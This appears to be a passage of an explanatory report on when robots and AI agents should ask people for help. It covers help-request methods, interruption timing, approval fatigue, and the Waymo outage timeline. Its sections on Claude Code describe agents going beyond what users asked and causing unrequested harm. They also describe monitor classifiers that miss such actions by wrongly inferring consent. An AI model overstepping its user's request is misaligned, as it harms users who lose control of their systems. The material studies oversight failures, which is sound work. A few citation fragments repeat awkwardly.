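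On 441 household instructions, the average loss was 0.28 points for Derner's gate and 0.40 for a conformal rule in the style of KnowNo. The loss was 0.57 when the prompt stated the penalties and the language model decided, so simply telling a model how bad each mistake is can't be relied on to produce good decisions. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests that contained them. But it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model simply chose a response.

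The advantage of Derner's gate over the conformal rule was statistically significant for only two of the six model configurations. It disappeared when he moved both methods, unchanged, from household instructions to instructions for a factory cell and a delivery robot, where the average losses were 0.052 and 0.053. The conformal rule's guarantee no longer applied there, but the rule still worked, perhaps because the new instructions were easier to classify. All of these tests used written instructions without a moving robot. Derner also scored the gates with the same penalties that his gate minimizes, and he had already seen test results when he defined the set of designs from which he selected it.

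### Robots that produce movements instead of plans

KnowNo chooses from a short list of named steps. Many newer robots instead run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots have no list of options to narrow, and an error can build up gradually as the arm drifts away from an object.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether the robot needed help, using the model's uncertainty about each piece of a movement. They used 160 attempts at four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot. One version learned from people's labels for every step, and another learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. The baseline was a conformal cut-off that aimed to miss no more than 20% of the steps at which the robot needed help.

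| Method | Correct decisions | Needed help that it requested | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, labels for every step | 89% | 78% | 80% |
| Classifier, outcomes only | 76% | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal cut-off | 48% | 82% | 32% |

The conformal cut-off met its target, but two thirds of its requests were unnecessary, so a guarantee against missed requests does not keep a robot from asking too often. The classifier with detailed labels did much better, but an expert had to judge every step of every attempt, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments were subjective. All the methods did worse when the researchers moved objects or added new ones. The experiment measured only whether the requests matched the labels. Nobody answered the requests, so the experiment does not show how many failures the help would have prevented.

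Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did measure how often the robot succeeded after getting help. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do and asks for the expert's movement if the difference is too large. To set the threshold, they ran whole held-out tasks with each candidate, counted the failures, and tested whether the true failure rate was below the limit. Of the thresholds that passed, they chose the one that led to the fewest requests. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks for one of the three robot models they tested.

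| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decision points at which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the scene looks unlike its stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When its probabilities are spread over many movements | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When it predicts a large difference from the expert | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Random requests raised the success rate by less than 3 points, while the same number of well-chosen requests raised it by 9. R2-VLA reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of three robot models and four sets of tasks. But the expert was another computer program, and a person might object to being asked at half of all decision points. Liu and colleagues also let the robot store the expert's corrections, and they had to recalibrate the threshold after each update because the new memories changed the robot's behaviour. *VLAConf*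 (2026) takes a related approach and estimates the chance that a task will succeed from a robot model's internal features.

These systems turn to the same kind of helper whatever the robot is unsure about. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) matches the request to the kind of uncertainty. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a language model that can also interpret images to compare the results with the instruction. It then applies a conformal cut-off to these options and to one more, "none of the above". If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, asking what the person meant would not help, so the robot asks a person to take control of the arm.

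The language model's confidence needed correcting before the cut-off was of much use. When someone asked the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, the model tended to choose that hole and overlook that the person might be left-handed. To correct this, Yuan and colleagues had the model list what the person might mean, with a probability for each, before judging the movements.

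In one test, a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, with 20 ambiguous instructions and a target of 85%. An earlier system without calibration completed 50% of these tasks and made a wrong movement in 40%. With calibration and questions, the robot completed 65%, made a wrong movement in 10%, and correctly called for help in the remaining 25%. After further training on people's corrections, it completed 80%, and 90% when the instructions were clear. With so few trials, each one changes a rate by 5 percentage points.

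People had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps on average, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and decided for themselves when to intervene. These figures count a spoken question as one step of steering the arm and leave out the resumption lag.

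## Choosing the moment and the wording of a request

A robot with a good estimate of p can decide which objects to ask about, but it must still choose when to ask. The worked example assumes that a person needs 15 seconds to get back to work and that the robot waits 50 seconds for an answer, but both figures depend largely on what the person is doing when the robot stops beside the table.

### A robot that waits for the right moment

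Banerjee and colleagues measured the effect of timing with 42 people in a mock factory. Participants built structures from wooden pieces, following instructions on a tablet under a time limit. Twice, the researchers faked a technical fault and sent them to wait on a couch for about six minutes. Meanwhile, a mobile robot kept coming in to ask for help with a small construction task of its own. It waited beside the participant for two minutes and left if it got no response.

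On each visit, the robot first stopped where it could see the participant. For 14 people, it approached after a random delay of 2 to 37 seconds. For another 14, a trained classifier determined when it approached, and for the rest, one of two human observers decided while watching the robot's camera feed.

The classifier used only what the robot's own camera could see, with no information about the person's schedule. Its inputs were where the person was looking (at the robot, to either side or down), the angles of their head and arms, and which objects were near them, such as a book, a cup, a phone or the work tablet. It rated short sequences of these observations, and the robot approached once the classifier had rated the person interruptible for 2.5 seconds without a break. An earlier version without the body angles kept switching its rating while the scene hardly changed.

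| | Random | Classifier | Human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching a busy person | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait before approaching an idle person | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Share of requests made during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median response lag, interruptions during builds | 48.2 s | 21.0 s | 12.4 s |
| Median number of requests ignored per person | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
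| Median rating of timing and consideration, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

When the observer chose the moment, people responded significantly faster, ignored fewer requests and rated the robot higher than in either of the other conditions. The evidence for the classifier is weaker. People rated the robot that used it as more considerate than the random one, but they ignored about as many of its requests, and the difference in response lag was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The classifier was trained partly on recordings of the random condition, made in the same room with the same tasks, so it would probably do worse in an unfamiliar office.

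Participants completed about the same number of tasks, including the robot's, no matter who chose when the robot made its requests (p = 0.8). Banerjee and colleagues think people protected their own work by ignoring the robot when they had too much to do. The work also stayed in view, which makes it easier to resume than a document covered by a message. Better timing therefore mainly helped the robot and improved people's opinion of it.

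The response lags exclude the time the robot spent watching from a distance. They also seem to cover every visit on which the robot arrived during a build, even if it waited until the build was over, because they include responses to the more cautious observer's robot, which never interrupted a build and had a median lag of 9.6 seconds. Adding the average wait to the median lag gives roughly 65 seconds for random timing, 67 for the classifier and 188 for the observer. Banerjee and colleagues do not count the initial wait as wasted, because the robot might find somebody else to ask in the meantime. If it just stands there, good timing makes its tasks take longer.

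### The example with good timing

If the office robot asks only at good moments, the exchange still takes 5 seconds, but the person needs only 3 seconds to resume, and the robot waits 12 seconds for its answer, which is equivalent to about 1 second of human time. The total falls from the equivalent of 25 seconds of human time to 9. The 3 seconds are an assumption, and the 12 seconds are close to the lag with the human observer, which no classifier has matched in this kind of test.

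| Object | Act | Ask at any moment | Ask at a good moment | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used paper cup | 17.2 s | −5.4 s | 10.6 s | 0 s |
| Half-full mug | −22 s | −11 s | 5 s | 0 s |
| Loose papers | −123 s | 32 s | 48 s | 0 s |

Asking about the mug is now worth 5 seconds, which is better than leaving it. The robot should still clear the cup without asking, because asking would prevent an expected loss of only 2.4 seconds.

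These gains disappear if the robot stands idle while it looks for a good moment to ask. If a second of robot time is worth a tenth of a second of human time, 50 seconds of idle watching cancel the whole value of asking about the mug, and 160 seconds cancel what good timing adds for the papers. The observers' robot watched busy people for longer than that. So the robot should keep clearing cups until the owner gets up or puts her phone down, and then come over.

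A robot that waits for a good moment to speak may speak too late. *TanCRAFT* (2026), a system that warns people about mistakes during assembly, has to speak early enough for them to redirect the piece in their hand. A question about papers on a meeting table can usually wait until the robot's next round, unless another group's booking starts in ten minutes. Fixed hours for questions, such as just after lunch, are a simple substitute for a classifier, but *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) suggests that rules based on the time of day may not be enough for a robot at home. It recommends weighing how urgent the matter is and whether family members are available.

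Human observers are also an imperfect standard. The two in the factory experiment had the same instructions, but one preferred to approach people just as they were finishing a build, and the other waited until they had finished.

### Learning which requests are worth making

Timing also depends on the robot's situation. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while checking its object detections on a screen. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules, and one with the learned policy. One fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

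| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot asked less often under the learned policy, and more of its requests led to something useful. Neither trust nor the time the robot took to recover after an alert differed significantly between the sessions.

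People reported the highest workload when the robot never asked, because they had to keep checking on it. This benefit of asking probably won't carry over to office workers, who aren't supervising the robot, unless they start to feel that they have to keep an eye on their mugs. Jiang and colleagues also studied calls for help, but their policy had no information about whether the supervisor was busy at that moment, which an office robot would also need. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, by Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, presents a model of how helpful people are towards an office robot.

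### One question at a time or several together

A person who answers six questions in a row returns to work only once. Suppose a meeting's organiser can decide about all six stacks of papers in a round. The table uses the same assumed times as before, with 5 seconds per answer.

| How the robot asks about six stacks | Person's time | Robot's wait, in human time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, at any moment | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s |
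| One at a time, at good moments | 48 s | 7 s | 55 s |
| Together, at any moment | 45 s | 8 s | 53 s |
| Together, at a good moment | 33 s | 4 s | 37 s |

Grouping questions saves nearly two thirds of the total time if the robot can't judge when people are free, and much less if it can. The saving may be somewhat smaller, because the video recorder experiments by Monk and colleagues showed that resuming takes longer after a longer interruption. If the organiser needed 30 seconds to resume instead of 15, grouped questions asked at any moment would take 68 seconds, less than half the 150 seconds for separate questions.

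When a robot groups its requests, people may stop looking at each item. Grouping saves about 16 seconds per stack compared with single questions at any moment, but loses 1.8 seconds for each percentage point drop in the share of mistakes people catch. If people catch every mistake when the robot asks about one stack at a time, grouping is worse once they catch fewer than about 91%. Compared with single questions at good moments, grouping at any moment saves less than half a second per stack, so almost any loss of attention outweighs the saving. No published experiment seems to compare grouped robot requests with single ones, so an office would have to measure the catch rate itself. A screen with six photographs and a separate answer for each is probably safer than the question "Shall I clear all six?"

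Grouping questions also has practical limits. If six stacks have six different owners, the robot still has to ask each owner separately. Collecting questions also delays the first one, and the robot has to travel back to the tables afterwards.

However, a robot that already has someone's attention can usefully ask another question. If the owner of the papers also owns the half-full mug, adding a question about the mug takes 5 seconds of her time and robot time worth another half second. Asking is then worth 8.5 seconds, although the robot should have left the mug alone if that had been its only question.

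### Yes-or-no questions and open questions

A confirmation request works well as a yes-or-no question because the robot has already chosen what to do. The person can answer with one word, which the robot is unlikely to misunderstand. The robot should name the object and the action, since "Can I take this?" could refer to the mug or the plate under it. According to the review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Knepper and co-authors built a system that made a robot's calls for help as unambiguous as possible. People helped faster and more accurately when the requests were precise than when they were general, and they preferred the precise ones.

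Some yes-or-no questions produce ambiguous answers. If the robot asks "Are you still using this, or can I take it?", a "yes" might mean either. The question may also rest on a mistake. In *All User Study Dialog Transcripts*, a household robot asks someone to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table, and the person replies that there are no scissors there. A robot that accepts only "yes" and "no" would miss that correction. An office worker might answer "take the cups, but leave the blue folder", so the robot needs to understand partial answers or at least treat them as refusals.

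An open question, such as "What should I do with these papers?", draws out more information than a yes-or-no question, and the answer may cover later cases. But the person has to think of the options, and the students in the walking experiment by Mannem and colleagues found an open question more distracting than no question. Open questions are better suited to a robot that has no plan yet or whose plans people keep refusing. If someone has refused the robot's plan for the same kind of folder three times, asking where such folders belong could save time.

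### Signals without speech

A robot can interrupt people before it says anything. Researchers at the University of Calgary tested this with a wheeled robot that had a cardboard box for a head and could not speak. Twenty people each sat in an office talking to an interviewer while the robot tried to interrupt in ten different ways. The participants then placed each attempt on a scale from least to most interruptive, and the researchers converted these placements to scores from 0 to 100.

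| Where the robot stopped | Slow approach | Fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the doorway | 19 | 35 |
| At the doorway | 24 | 33 |
| Next to the person | 44 | 64 |

Coming close made the robot significantly more interruptive than staying outside, and speed made a significant difference when it was close. Neither turning back and forth on the spot nor the direction of its gaze had a significant effect. When the robot rushed up with its head moving erratically, almost everyone thought it was signalling an emergency, and several people guessed that there was a fire. Everyone saw the movements in the same order, so the order may have affected the scores. Nobody had to answer the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would reply to each signal.

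For questions about mugs and papers, it makes sense to start at the quiet end of this scale. The robot can stop a few metres away, turn towards the owner and show a light, which a busy person can ignore without being rude. But people may miss a quiet signal or misread it. One person in Calgary didn't notice the robot outside the door, and others suspected it of eavesdropping. If the papers can't wait, the robot could come closer and speak. Otherwise, it could leave them where they are.

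### Polite wording

Research on polite robots mostly draws on Brown and Levinson's theory, which *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* summarizes. A bald request is direct and doesn't soften the imposition. Positive politeness softens it by being friendly and optimistic, and negative politeness by showing consideration and avoiding conflict. An off-record request only hints at what the speaker wants.

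Srinivasan and Takayama (2016), in *Help Me Please*, compared such strategies for a robot that needs help. Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil, in *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, report that positive politeness was the most effective in that work, which relied largely on an online survey. In their own experiment, a small humanoid robot asked 45 people on a university campus to open a door. Of the 15 people who heard each wording, 8 helped when the robot said "please", 7 when it made a friendly remark about their being taller than it, and 4 when it only hinted that the door was in its way. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31), and the robot used each wording on a different day.

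People who helped and people who refused differed more clearly in whether they wanted more information. Of those who refused, 73% said they would have liked to know more about the robot's abilities or its next action, compared with 32% of those who helped (p = 0.002). Some may have been justifying their refusal after the fact, but a robot can easily add a few words about what it will do next, such as "I'll put them in the tray by the door".

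Designers should judge the wording of a confirmation request by how often people refuse actions they don't want, not by how often they agree. A robot needs agreement when it asks someone to open a door, but when it asks whether to clear away papers, it needs a true answer, including a "no" from an owner who still wants them. Charming wording that gets more people to agree could also lead them to refuse fewer unwanted actions, though none of these experiments tested that. Designers should also make refusing as easy as agreeing.

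Politeness beyond the basics has uncertain benefits. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* describes earlier findings on polite robots as mixed. People interviewed for *Should robots be polite* mostly expected fixed courtesies such as "thank you", and did not expect a robot to adapt its manners to them. A request such as "May I clear these papers, please?" is probably polite enough.

### Acting unless someone objects

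If a robot gives notice instead of asking, people who don't mind can carry on working, and the robot can schedule the job. But the robot will also go ahead when somebody is too busy to react.

Requests to busy people go unanswered often enough to matter. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, about a fifth of them apparently got no response within two minutes, although the robot stood in front of the person and had spoken.

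People can also miss mistakes while they are watching. Terashima and colleagues gave diners a button to stop a robot waiter. The diners pressed it in 8 of the 15 tasks the robot was getting wrong, and the other 7 tasks failed. The researchers expect people to catch fewer mistakes when they watch less closely. With a catch rate of 8 in 15, giving notice about the loose papers is worth −27 seconds even if reading the notice takes no time, and giving notice about the mug is worth −3 seconds, so the robot should leave both alone if it can't ask.

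So a notice is mainly useful for actions that the robot could almost take unasked, such as moving the papers to a labelled tray. In that case, a notice would prevent an expected loss of about 3 seconds, so it should take less than that to read. A sign on the robot might be quick enough, but a spoken announcement to the whole room would not.

People also need a realistic amount of time to object. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. For mistakes in the first step, they took an average of 5 seconds from the start of the robot's action, and at most 13 seconds. Someone who is typing needs longer, since the median response lag at random moments in the mock factory was 48 seconds. A ten-second countdown would usually end before that person responded.

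The robot must also be able to act safely on an objection when it comes. *CIRRA* (2026) notes that a robot interrupted at the wrong point can drop what it is holding. Its designers label each skill as one that can stop immediately, only at the next safe point, or only after it has finished. On a humanoid robot working at two tables, the system always switched to new instructions at the right point, while planners without such labels did so at most 52% of the time on average. The office robot can't just freeze while holding a full mug, so the time for objections should end before it picks the mug up, and a late "stop" should make it put the mug back.

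Simulations give another reason for caution about acting unasked. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) found that some existing methods for household robots created more work than they saved once the simulated resident adapted to the robot's actions. Earlier tests missed this because their simulated residents behaved the same whatever the robot did.

A robot should never treat silence as consent when it lacks the authority to act, as with entering a private room or touching someone, when the loss would be large and hard to undo, or when the person who could object is away. In these cases, a robot that gets no answer should leave things as they are. An office can agree in advance that silence is enough for certain objects, for example that the robot may clear cups a minute after it announces itself. That agreement gives standing permission only from the people who made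 it, so it doesn't cover a cup that a visitor has left on the table.

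## Keeping approvals attentive when requests are frequent

Asking for confirmation prevents mistakes only if someone reads the question before answering. People who must approve many requests become less attentive, and this approval fatigue lowers the catch rate. In the worked example, asking about the loose papers is better than leaving them alone only if people catch at least about 82% of the unwanted clearings. An office can't tell from how often its staff say yes whether they catch that many.

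### Approval rates and catch rates

If people don't want 2% of a robot's actions, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and someone who says yes without reading approves 100%. When the robot clears papers, 5% of clearings are unwanted, so a perfect reviewer approves 95% of the requests, while a reviewer who catches only 14% of the mistakes approves 99.3%. In ten rounds the robot asks about 60 stacks. The perfect reviewer refuses about three times and the careless one perhaps once or not at all, a difference that chance can easily hide.

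A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret, because the robot may have improved or people may have stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?*, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)

A study of how software practitioners grant permissions suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than from growing trust.

Microsoft's Windows Vista asked for approval before any change to the system. Fathi reports in *User Account Control* that people at first saw such a prompt in 50% of their sessions, and in 33% after an update. Home users with administrator rights approved 89% of the prompts before the update and 91% after it, even though prompts had become rarer. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit, though attentive people would also have approved most prompts, since they had often started the change themselves. One user complained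 of being asked to confirm "what I just told the computer to do."

Microsoft's laboratory tests are better evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why a Vista prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs for Windows 7, 83% could give the reason. People can know why a prompt appeared and still approve a bad request, so neither figure measures how often they catch one, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a clearer question. Windows 7 also prompted people less often. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four notification levels. The default level no longer prompted people when they changed Windows' own settings, but still did when other programs tried to change the computer.

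### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest recent test of how often people catch dangerous requests comes from software. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

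Testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

Even early in the session, 83% of testers missed the command, which fatigue within the session can't explain. They may have formed a habit of approving requests in earlier work, found the commands hard to read, or cared little about a workspace that wasn't theirs. If so, breaks would at best return the catch rate to its early level of 17%.

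In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's single actions but rejected 39% of its plans. They probably read plans more closely. But a person may also reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans.

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had given them too little information. Office workers who tire of a robot's questions about cups may likewise tell it to stop asking, and it would then stop asking about papers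 too.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making an automated check the default. The testers worked in an artificial workspace with none of their own files at stake, and the test didn't involve a physical robot. An office worker may also recognise her own notes much more easily than a destructive command, so the catch rate in an office could be far higher than 13.6%.

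### What these rates would mean for the papers

Two smaller studies found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

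In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them bad. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt caught 45% of the bad requests. Those who saw the original instruction, the history of the file involved and a sentence stating what the action would bring about caught 76%.

The table shows the results of applying the rule for the papers with these rates and the other assumed figures unchanged. Because the rates come from very different settings, the results are an illustration, not a forecast for an office. For comparison, leaving the papers alone is worth 0 seconds and clearing them without asking is worth −123 seconds.

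| Where the catch rate comes from | Catch rate | Value of asking about the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer (assumed) | 100% | 32 s |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 76% | −12 s |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | −41 s |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 45% | −67 s |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 17% | −117 s |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | −124 s |
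| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −139 s |

At every measured rate, the robot should leave the papers where they are. At 13.6%, asking before clearing them is slightly worse than just clearing them, because the answers prevent too few mistakes to justify the interruptions.

The fuller screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also slowed the median decision from 16 seconds with the plain prompt to 33, and raised refusals of good requests from 8% to 14%. Adding 17 seconds to an office question would take that much more of the owner's time, plus robot time worth another 1.7 seconds. If owners also refused 14% of the clearings they wanted, people would lose a further 8 seconds, and asking would be worth about −38 seconds instead of −12. Most of the improvement in catching bad requests came from giving people the facts at all. A group that saw the same facts as a list in time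 order caught 67.5%, and the difference between that list and the stated consequence could be due to chance.

Both studies probably overstate how often people would catch bad requests in daily work, because bad requests were so common in the studies. In the office, only one stack in 20 is still in use, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when bad requests are rare. The catch rates also depend on who decides which actions are bad. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't asked for the call, but they may have been glad of it. Excluding that call raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%.

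### Requests with known answers

An office can measure how often people catch bad requests by mixing in some that they should refuse. For example, an owner agrees that one of her stacks of paper must stay, and the robot later asks a colleague who knows this whether it may clear the stack. If the colleague says yes, the robot moves the papers to a tray and the evaluator returns them.

If someone refuses 16 test requests containing mistakes in a row, the office can be 95% confident that their catch rate is above 82%. But a person who catches 95% of mistakes would pass this test only 44% of the time. If the test instead used 41 requests and allowed up to three misses, the same person would pass 85% of the time. At one test request per round and two rounds a day, 41 requests take about four weeks. Pooling several people's answers is faster but can hide one person who approves everything.

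The test stacks have to look like ordinary ones, because a large "do not remove" sign would make the catch rate look too high. The evaluator should also count how often people refuse to let the robot clear a stack that the owner wants cleared, because someone who refuses every request catches every mistake. It seems fair to tell staff that some requests are tests, without saying which.

Tests may also keep people alert, because adding one test to every six real requests raises the share that people should refuse from 5% to almost 19%. The measured catch rate may therefore fall when the tests stop, so the office should keep a few going. If the rate stays below 82%, the robot should stop asking about papers and leave them where they are.

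### Experiments with supervised robots

No one seems to have published such a test with a physical robot that asks about routine actions. The closest studies used US Army simulators, in which people accepted or rejected an agent's plans for several vehicles.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested changes of route, some of them wrong. When people had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding information that made the situation ambiguous had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference. *Humans and Autonomy*, a review by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*

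, reports that short explanations reduced over-reliance on the agent in this line of research, while superfluous information hurt performance.

This favours having an office robot add one relevant fact, such as how long the papers have been on the table, rather than a full account of its reasoning. Saying how sure it is may also help. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing the agent's uncertainty helped people most in rejecting plans they should have rejected, but experiments with a small squad robot found no such benefit.

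When someone wrongly approves a request, they may not have looked, or they may have looked and misjudged. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* used eye movements to tell these apart. An office could do something similar by measuring how long people keep the robot's photograph open. People who never open it are probably getting too many requests, and people who study it but still approve a bad request need a better picture.

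These experiments also made bad suggestions common. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), the agent was wrong in three of eight missions. Participants performed better when they saw more of its reasoning, and their workload and response times did not increase. However, their only job was to supervise vehicles, so the robot had no other work to interrupt.

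### Fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe, because routine requests use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. If an office robot asks about all 60 objects in a round, the 54 questions that aren't worth asking take attention away from the six about papers.

Asking for fewer approvals doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one of Yan's conditions, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to people, including all 7 that went beyond the task. People blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the 60% blocked by people who had to review every action. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

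A robot that estimates p well enough to pick out the dangerous cases should often leave them alone, which can remove most of the questions. In the earlier example, a robot that could pick out the 10% of stacks with a p of 45.5% averaged 38 seconds per stack by clearing the rest and asking a perfect reviewer about those. If it leaves those stacks alone instead, the average is 37.5 seconds and nobody has to answer any questions. Asking about them would be better only if the reviewer's catch rate were above 99.5%, because almost half of them are still in use.

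### Approving a whole plan

The robot could also show its plan for a round and ask for approval once. If the meeting's organiser decides about all six stacks together, asking takes about 9 seconds per stack instead of 25, and the catch rate above which asking is better than leaving the stacks falls from 82% to about 73%. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people might read a plan, though nobody has shown that they catch more mistakes that way.

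A plan can reveal problems that people would miss in single requests. Clearing the papers or wiping the whiteboard after a meeting may be harmless, but doing both can destroy the only record of what people decided. Hossain and colleagues studied the software version of this problem, in which each step looks acceptable but the result breaks the user's original instruction. Stating the overall consequence didn't help when the problem depended on several linked steps: people approved 7 of 30 such requests with the statement and 7 of 30 with the list. A plan for the office should therefore show the objects and where each will go, not just a summary.

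Approval also goes out of date. If somebody sits down at the table after the organiser approves the plan, the robot should check again before it touches anything there.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

Restricting what the robot can do protects people even when nobody reads its approval requests. For example, having it move papers to a labelled tray is worth 51 seconds per stack without any approval. The office can also keep the robot out of rooms where mistakes would be serious.

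The drawback of keeping a robot out of certain areas is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the software equivalent, a sandbox that isolates the agent from anything it could damage, as safe but laborious because each new ability needs its own configuration. An office that fences off its meeting rooms has to clear them by hand or keep revising the limits as the rooms change use.

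### Automated review

A second program can check the robot's choices in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines actions that could do harm and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

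The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. At the stakes in the loose papers example, that improvement is worth about one second per stack, while asking a question takes 25 seconds.

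Replacing the person with a classifier carries serious risks. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company wrote that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

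The counterargument is that few people review requests carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions as severe as damage to a live system, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode and another model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the tester study. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

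The case for asking a person is stronger in an office. If an automated check stopped 89% of unwanted clearings and allowed all the others, clearing papers with it would be worth 37 seconds, more than asking a perfect reviewer. But Claude Code's classifier has access to the user's request, while a check on the robot may have only the same camera image that left the robot with a 5% chance of a mistake. The check could detect a signed contract that the robot took for a printout, but the image would not show that the owner needs her notes tomorrow. The check also has no authority to let the robot into a private room.

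A program could instead learn to predict each person's answers, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes for access to personal data. A program trained on careless answers would learn to approve carelessly, so the office should train it on answers that people had time to think about.

Hossain and colleagues recommend leaving clear cases to the automated check and sending a person those it can't decide, with a note of what evidence is missing. In the office, the robot might ask, "I can't tell whether these notes are finished. May I move them to the tray?" The person may still approve an unwanted action. In Yan's results, the model passed all seven unwanted actions to a person, and people approved 46% of them, so the office still has to test the people who answer the remaining questions.

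## Providing enough people to answer many robots

In the cases so far, each request went to someone near the robot who had no other robots to answer. A company that runs hundreds of robots may instead send their requests to a small remote staff. How long a robot waits then depends on how many others send requests at the same time. The best-documented failure of such a system involves driverless taxis in San Francisco.

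### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but its *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car might also ask for a confirmation check. The car then waits until one of Waymo's remote staff answers, according to the company's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

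The times below come from that filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives the city's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
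| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
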